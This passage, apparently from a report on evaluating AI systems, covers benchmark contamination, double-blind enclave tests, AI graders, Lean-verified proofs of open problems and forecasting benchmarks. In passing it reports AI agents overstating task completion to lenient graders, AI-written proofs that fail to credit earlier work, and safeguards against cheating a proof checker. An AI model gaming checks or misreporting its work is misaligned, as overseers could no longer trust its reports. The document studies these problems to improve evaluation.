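Scores can also rise without any leak. Trask and colleagues mention a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' replies, and published the best result. Suppose a developer did the same with a 300-question exam, and all 27 versions were really 90% accurate. If chance affected each version's score independently, the best score would be about 93% or 94% on average.

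Keeping questions secret prevents most leaks, but it also keeps outsiders from finding errors. Outside reviewers could work through HLE because they had the questions. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and its main collection had been complete for more than 15 months when Epoch released the corrections. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping questions secret and publishing the procedures, which would let outsiders see how the makers checked the answers but not discover that a particular answer is wrong.

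### Double-blind evaluation

If evaluators send secret questions to the system through a company's ordinary interface, the company receives them as readable text and could later train on them, even by accident. The alternative is for the company to give evaluators the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but companies guard these closely.

Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid this on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with prompts that Google could not read. AVERI, an institute for evaluating AI systems, ran one test using unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the MLCommons consortium. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another using its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

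The tests ran in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the operator of the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure, which uses software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. One party starts the enclave. The processor produces a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a secret key that derives from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
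2. The company uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the code for the test.
3. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
4. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

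The evaluators never saw Gemini's weights, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses. In AVERI's test, its staff decrypted and judged the responses, and they knew whose model they were testing. "Double-blind" therefore means something different here than in a drug trial, where neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug.

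The pilot did not fully meet its own design. Google's code for running Gemini relied on proprietary components that the engineers could not replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The evaluators also relied on a Google service to sign and verify the report of what the enclave was running. Nobody outside could rebuild some of the underlying software to check that the fingerprint matched.

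More fundamentally, an enclave protects data on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators wanted to keep the prompts from. The prompts were probably still much safer than in an ordinary test, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than an enclave is meant to require.

A fingerprint of the software also does not establish that Google loaded the same weights its customers use. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that such a test can run but not how reliable Gemini is. The enclave does not affect whether AVERI's staff judged the responses correctly.

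### Testing AI graders against expert labels

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers by comparing them with the key, but longer answers need a human reader or an AI grader. Researchers measure how often an AI grader is right by comparing its marks with experts' marks.

JudgeBench (2024), an early test of this kind, drew questions from existing datasets and asked graders to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. Strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

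In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied when AI graders make mistakes. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. Because the graders were among the six models, the researchers knew which questions each grader could answer itself.

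Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was used to measure agreement with the experts. When GPT-4o chose between two answers using its own answer as a reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not. Replacing that reference with a correct answer written by a person restored much of the lost agreement. With such a reference, even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could outperform GPT-4o without one.

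These models are old, and newer ones can answer many more questions. But the result suggests that much of a grader's accuracy comes from knowing the answer, whether it works the answer out itself or gets it from the reference. A human-written reference can therefore improve the grader's marks only on questions that a person can already answer.

Wrong references can also make grading less reliable than having no reference. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, grading with deliberately wrong references gave a kappa of 0.21, compared with 0.46 without references. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the references, written by GPT-4, that MT-Bench supplied for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Fifteen of them had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

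Proofs are a harder test for graders, because a solution can reach the right final answer by wrong reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that three leading models wrote to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

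Twenty-nine AI graders then marked the same steps. Each grader's score was its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. A grader that accepts everything gets 50%. GPT-5 did best with 86.5%, while GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%. GPT-5 scored 70.6% when asked to name the first mistake in a solution.

The paper also gives the harmonic mean of the two shares, so both values can be calculated. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps, but its recall, the share of real faults that a check finds, was only about 14%. GPT-5's two shares are about 94% and 79%. If the lower one is its recall, as the pattern among weaker graders suggests, GPT-5 accepted about one wrong step in five.

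Good scores on easier problems predicted performance on Hard2Verify poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specifically to check mathematical steps, scored 78.3 at finding first errors on ProcessBench, an older benchmark, but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

AI graders are similarly too lenient with computer-using agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 records of agents attempting tasks, each with screenshots and the agent's stated reasoning. Three people independently decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The 27 AI graders in the study were far more likely to accept a failed attempt than to reject a successful one, especially when the agent had declared the task complete.

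The best graders looked adequate on the full set. On OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 difficult cases, the best scored below 70% and the average was 52%, about the same as chance. The researchers drew most of these cases from those that had divided the human annotators, so the drop is largest where people also found the verdict hard. Although the researchers rechecked the labels for these cases, those labels are probably the least certain in the set.

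Comparing an AI system's judgements with experts' is less informative when the experts disagree about the standard itself. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the company Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built graders for AI-written news answers. They interviewed experts, turned their reasoning into written standards, and tuned each grader to reproduce experts' labels. On whether answers were politically neutral, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The grader scored 0.86 against their consensus, on a different scale that combines false alarms and misses. This score shows that the grader reproduced this particular panel's decisions quite well.

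### Questions that no expert could write

A high score on a sound, secret exam shows that a system is usually right on questions that experts can write, answer and agree about. Making an exam narrows this set of questions a good deal. GPQA Diamond leaves out questions on which its specialists disagreed. Krumdick and colleagues excluded 14% of the answers they collected because the people marking them reached no clear verdict. Zhai and colleagues repaired HLE questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought specialists could reliably establish the right answer.

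The reviewers left 689 of HLE's 2,500 questions unsettled. If a system were right on 90% of the 1,811 they accepted or revised, its accuracy on all 2,500 could be anywhere from 65% to 93%. Among the questions that failed their first check, the reviewers could not judge most of the answers in engineering and the humanities, but they could usually decide in mathematics and biology. A good overall score would therefore be much weaker evidence of reliability in engineering and the humanities than in mathematics and biology.

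Even so, these benchmarks justify some reliance on judgements that the user cannot check. Non-specialists with web access answered about a third of GPQA's questions correctly. Someone in their position who faces a similar question would do much better to trust a system that scores 90% on the benchmark than to work it out alone. This inference is sound because specialists could check the system's answers to questions like the user's.

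In Amazon's results, experts who were often wrong on their own could usually recognise the better answer when somebody presented the evidence for it. An exam can therefore include some questions that its writers would have got wrong, provided that experts can follow the argument for the right answer. Experts cannot produce or correct an answer key for questions where they cannot follow that argument.

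A high exam score has at least two explanations that matter for questions people cannot check. The system may reason well about the subject, or it may have learned to give the answers that experts would give. Either kind of system would score well on an exam written by experts, but their answers should differ where the experts are wrong. Questions with errors in the answer key are therefore the most informative part of the exam, because a system that only imitated experts would tend to repeat their mistakes.

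The HLE revisions offer some evidence that models do not simply reproduce question writers' mistakes. On the changed questions, the models in the table scored between 8% and 20% against the original version and about 50% against the revised one. But the reviewers had used models' answers to help find the errors, and they had rewritten some of the problems, so in those cases the models were answering a different question. A better test would use errors that experts had found without help from AI systems. Researchers could give those questions, in their original wording, to models trained before the corrections appeared, and count how often each model gave the old answer and the corrected one.

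## Expert review and formal proof of answers to open problems

An open problem has no known answer for a system to memorise or imitate, but experts must judge the system's answer without a correct one to compare it with. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a proof sets out the steps of its argument. A reader can check those steps without knowing the result beforehand, and sometimes a computer can check them.

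People can also be wrong about whether a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the announcement a misinterpretation. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed.

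### Solutions that mathematicians kept back

Answers are easier to review when somebody has already solved the question but not published the solution. *First Proof* (2026) describes ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research. The organisers posted encrypted answers online, gave everyone a week to attempt the questions and then released the solutions. They did not grade the attempts, so entrants mostly reported their own results.

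OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that the company first claimed six solutions, withdrew one, and then said at least five were likely to be right. Publicly available models solved two. OpenAI's model did not work entirely on its own, since the company had experts review its output and asked it to expand on some answers.

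The organisers ran a second batch of ten problems as a formal benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists the four systems they tested: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on publicly available models. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions, two or three for each, without knowing whose they were. Referees could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof, as they can at a journal. Scientific American reports that the referees met for two days of intensive review, whereas a typical proof takes half a year or more to review.

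On seven of the ten problems, at least one system received a passing grade. The four systems made 39 of a possible 40 submissions, so they almost always offered an answer, including on the three problems where none passed. At least 11 of the 39 submissions (28%) were for those three problems, so anyone who treated every submission as a solution would have relied on at least 11 answers that the referees did not pass.

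*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that the systems' argument differed from the known solution on three problems. The mathematician's own proof helped the referees less on these problems, because they still had to follow an unfamiliar argument. Several submissions also failed to credit earlier work, so badly that the organisers would have considered it plagiarism if the author were human.

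### Questions without a known solution

*UQ* (2025) takes questions that had no accepted answer on the websites they came from and uses AI graders to screen models' answers. The graders are instructed to work out at least a partial solution, compare the answer with it, and reject anything incomplete or containing an error. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders were much less accurate on questions they could not answer themselves. An answer to an unsolved question that passes this screen is therefore a good candidate for human review, but there is little other evidence that it is correct.

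A program can check some answers more reliably. If the problem asks for an object, such as a graph with certain properties, testing a proposed one takes little computation, even though finding one may be very hard. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems of this type. Even so, Epoch removed two in July 2026 because their checking programs did not recognise correct solutions well enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a solution counts in the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

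Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement instead. For FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released in September 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures (statements that nobody had proved or disproved) from the open problems on his site. He looked for problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

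A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the run, but Epoch did not count it. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and at the actual prices the solution cost $405.

Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with larger budgets, and solved a total of five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000. Astra solved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved two others in only one of three attempts each, so one failure is weak evidence that a system cannot solve a problem. But it failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures.

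These scores measure how often a system finds a proof, not how often it is right when it claims to have one. Astra could test its drafts in Lean as it worked, and its 66 uncounted attempts produced no verified proof within $300. The score therefore does not measure how many wrong proofs Astra would have offered if it had written in English with nothing to check its work.

### What a formal proof establishes

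To check a proof in Lean, a person needs only a correct formal statement of the problem and confidence in the checking software. FrontierMath Erdős uses a program called Comparator, designed to withstand attempts to cheat. It works as follows:

1. Epoch supplies a trusted copy of the conjecture, written in Lean.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in isolation, so that code hidden in it cannot alter the verdict.
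3. It confirms that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement and has not changed any definition on which that statement depends.
4. It rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This excludes "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap in a proof.
5. It runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each logical step.

A bug in Lean or Comparator could still let a false proof through, though Epoch expects this to be extremely rare. A much more common risk is that the Lean statement differs from the question people meant to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. For one of the other three, the answer depended on what "density" meant.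 The agent had disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remained open.

Of the 68 conjectures in Epoch's benchmark, 50 come from Formal Conjectures, a public library. Its page on Lean Reservoir, *Formal Conjectures*, encourages people to fix incorrect statements. AI systems wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch warned that errors might remain because its staff are not Lean experts, and said it was seeking further review. Checking a short statement is far less work than checking a long proof, but a person still has to check the statement.

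A faithful formal statement can also be weaker than the headlines suggest. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours to produce it, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The theorem is that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without such a force.

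A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an argument for this that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof was valid even though the original argument was wrong.

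Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires control of four more derivatives of a function than the result it bounds, but the closest Lean version requires five, so it proves something weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

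The main theorem is therefore much better supported than the paper's intermediate results. Lean may have checked only a weaker version of an intermediate result that another mathematician might want to reuse. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in translating mathematical text into a formal language. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the three of them did.

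Formal proof can also take a lot of work. An OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that was missing from Lean's library.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof and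 about 216 do not.

If a result has a Lean proof that formalizes the manuscript's claim correctly, the result is almost certainly true, even if the manuscript contains mistakes. For the other results, readers have only the written argument. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without Lean proofs might have faults. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

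OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

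Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this is not a reliable estimate of the error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. All three withdrawals also resulted from one mistake, so the manuscripts amount to fewer than 722 independent tests of the model.

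Many of the manuscripts are hard to review, and if specialists give up on a paper, the lack of reported errors in it is not evidence that it is right. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was more favourable, telling Scientific American that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors, Infobae reports.

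A random sample would give much stronger evidence. If experts reviewed 30 randomly chosen main results from the 216 without Lean proofs and found none wrong, the rule of three would support the claim that fewer than about 10% of the 216 are wrong. The experts would have to persist with the unreadable papers, because replacing them with clearer ones would bias the sample.

### Research without a proof checker

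Most research can't be checked by a program like Lean. For example, no program can verify that a paper about how to train AI models better chose suitable experiments and drew sensible conclusions from them. Researchers sometimes test AI-written papers by sending them to scientific conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider this a poor test because conference reviewers are overworked and their verdicts are often low-quality and partly random.

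They instead used a design called shadow evaluation, in which an AI agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The authors have spent months on the question, and the agent cannot look up their answer. The design resembles First Proof, except that the question is open-ended and the grading depends entirely on judgement.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results because the agents had not made substantial progress on the research questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the papers.

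The experiment separates an agent's ability to write working code and complete experiments from its ability to find a useful answer. The two are easy to confuse because working code and completed experiments make a report look like sound research, and a reviewer short of time might check nothing else. The researchers could tell that a useful answer was missing because they knew what one would look like.

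Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. An agent that succeeds on 78% of such papers would still fail on two random ones about 5% of the time, so even a system that usually succeeds could have had these results. The two papers were also not a random sample of research, and their authors may have undervalued approaches unlike their own. Both verdicts were rejections, so the study cannot show how often such reviewers would accept a bad result.

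### Reviewers who could not have done the work

The graders in that study had already done the work themselves, whereas no reviewer has solved a real open problem beforehand. This matters less in mathematics, because a referee can often confirm that each step of an argument follows even if they would never have thought of it. It is a bigger problem when the reviewer must judge whether an experiment was the right one to run, or whether the author has overlooked an explanation.

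The chance that an accepted proof is correct also depends on how often the system's proofs are correct. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones, because a fluent proof can hide a gap. If half of the system's proofs are correct, about 83% of those that pass review will be correct. On harder problems, where only one proof in ten is correct, the figure falls to about 35%, even if reviewers are equally accurate. They would probably be less accurate, since proofs of harder problems are more difficult to check.

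A second reviewer raises that 35% to about 71% if the two make their mistakes independently. Their agreement adds much less if both tend to miss the same well-hidden gaps.

Sometimes outsiders cannot review the work at all. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until it is released, everyone else has to rely on OpenAI and the committee.

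### Successes without a count of failures

Companies choose which answers to announce. OpenAI described its August 2026 release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, as a selection. The company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Experts who read the work closely also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

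FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every result. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* draws conjectures at random, which also allows conclusions about the larger collection they came from. A fixed list also helps readers judge results produced outside the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of its 68 conjectures, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Bloom had chosen the conjectures before that release, so OpenAI could not have picked the list to suit its successes. Nobody knows how many attempts the solutions took, however, so 17 out of 68 is not any one system's success rate.

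OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems for the October release. The 372 families are about 9% of that number, though the company published only the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants it to publish the failures as well. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI also said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that Sutherland told Scientific American such claims should count as unverified until outsiders can repeat the results with the model.

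Publishing only a system's apparent solutions misleads readers more when nobody can check the answers formally. Suppose a system attempts 4,000 problems, solves 200 and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the other 3,800. It then has 390 apparent solutions, of which 190 are wrong. If the company publishes all 390, nearly half of its announced results will be false, even though the system wrote a misleading proof for fewer than one problem in twenty. Lean would reject the 190 wrong proofs, so readers could trust the rest. They would still overestimate the system's chance of solving the next problem if the company did not mention the 3,800 failures.

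## Forecasts scored after the event

When an AI system gives a 60% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month, not even an expert can check the forecast until the bank announces its decision. Testers can collect judgements on questions that nobody can answer at the time and later score nearly all of them. The system cannot have memorised the answers, because they do not exist yet. It also gains nothing by repeating experts' mistakes, as it might on an exam whose answer key the experts wrote.

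Testers need a clear rule for deciding what happened. For example, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ask whether the first official estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, and name the statistical release that settles the question. A forecasting record therefore covers only events that somebody could define this precisely in advance.

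### The Brier score and its parts

Most forecasts are probabilities, so a single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. An event with a true chance of 60% fails to happen 40% of the time. Testers average over many forecasts instead, usually with the Brier score:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given for event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

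Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, split the score into three parts, using a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, a tester groups the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and r, the share of all events that happened, averaged the same way. It is high when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), which depends only on the questions.

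Suppose a system makes 100 forecasts, all at 80%, and 70 of the events happen. Each of those 70 contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the other 30 contributes 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (2.8 + 19.2)/100 = 0.22. Miscalibration is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is zero, because the system gave every event the same probability.

Suppose a second system gives 90% to 60 of the same events, of which 54 happen, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 happen. It is perfectly calibrated, and its resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, so it scores 0.15. Perfect calibration would have improved the first system's score only to 0.21, so most of the second system's advantage comes from distinguishing likelier events from less likely ones.

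Some sets of questions are harder to predict than others, so a score means little unless it is compared with that of a simple forecast. Li and colleagues used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, scored 0.183 without web access on about 1,500 questions that settled after its knowledge cutoff. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored 0.216. The model's knowledge of individual events therefore reduced the error by only about 15%.

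Nobody knows how much forecasting error a perfect forecaster could remove, since some events may be unpredictable from any evidence available beforehand. Scott Alexander's blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and film takings. Alexander still thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best human forecasters. An AI system that matches those forecasters could therefore be close to the limit of what is predictable or far from it.

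### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, it has two kinds of question. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program writes the dataset questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Both kinds count equally towards the overall score.

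In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The gap had largely closed by July 2026, when the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

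For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing there is none. The Institute says the results fit parity better than they fit a lead for the AI systems.

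The AI systems have done best on dataset questions, where they can look up long series of figures and work out how often similar changes happened before. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the Institute's preliminary ranking for these questions. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

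However, superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but its objection still means that the result covers only how superforecasters performed under those conditions.

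### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions during the same period. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. If the bots had been chosen for their results on the shared questions, part of their success would have been due to luck.

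Metaculus reports that the bot team scored −1.25 per question against the Pros, where 0 means equal performance. The scale is logarithmic, and this score means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the Pros did. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result does not show which team was better. In the four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bot team had scored between −8.9 and −20.

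*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap of −0.26 for the following season. The Pros' lead was again not statistically significant, nor was the bots' improvement since spring. The combined forecast of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08, so adding weaker bots to the team did not help. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer's Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent tournament successes as closer to exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. The matched tournaments are better evidence, and they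 suggest a team of the best bots is now about as accurate as a team of professionals on questions that settle within a few months.

### Forecasting with a market price in view

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on its market questions, so a system can score well by repeating that price. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, calculated that 442 of them had scored worse than the price they were shown. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none had beaten the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

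Copying a good market is a sensible way to forecast, but people who need a judgement on an unreplicated finding or the safety of a new AI agent usually have no market to consult. If a system forecast well by copying market prices, its record would be very little evidence of how well it would judge these questions.

Close agreement with a market does not prove that a model copied it, though. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup about a day before each kick-off. Every model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting odds. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts and reasoned mostly about how the teams were playing. It may have read the odds without mentioning them, or reached similar numbers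 from the same public information.

None of the four models beat the market, which had a Brier score of 0.469 against their 0.471 to 0.483. These scores add the errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so they run higher than scores on yes-or-no questions. Gemini was the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence in its favoured result most closely matched its success rate, but it had the worst overall score of the four.

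All four models favoured the same result in 92% of matches, and when they agreed they were right only about twice as often as they were wrong. Someone who found all four unanimous would have learned little more than from asking one. Li and colleagues also found that different models tend to make mistakes on the same questions, a pattern called correlated errors, and that this overlap is greater for recent events. The average correlation between different models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions settled by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those settled from the middle of 2025.

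Betting profits are better evidence that a system's forecasts contain information the market price lacks, since repeating the price earns nothing. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A gain of that size could be luck, and companies with losses have less reason to publicise them. In the World Cup test, three of the four models lost money on bets against the market's favourite, and the fourth made only five such bets.

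In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) hid the market price from the models they tested. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they ran searches on 150 open market questions through four search services and saved the results. After the questions settled, each model forecast from the same saved pages. All the models were less accurate than the market. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. A developer who replaces the search service therefore can't assume that the model's old record still applies.

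### Asking about events that have already happened

With live tests, a developer who changes a forecasting system in January may not know until spring whether the change helped, and by then the new version has answered different questions from the old one. In pastcasting, researchers instead ask about events that happened after the system's knowledge cutoff but before the test. They can score the answers immediately and compare several versions on identical questions.

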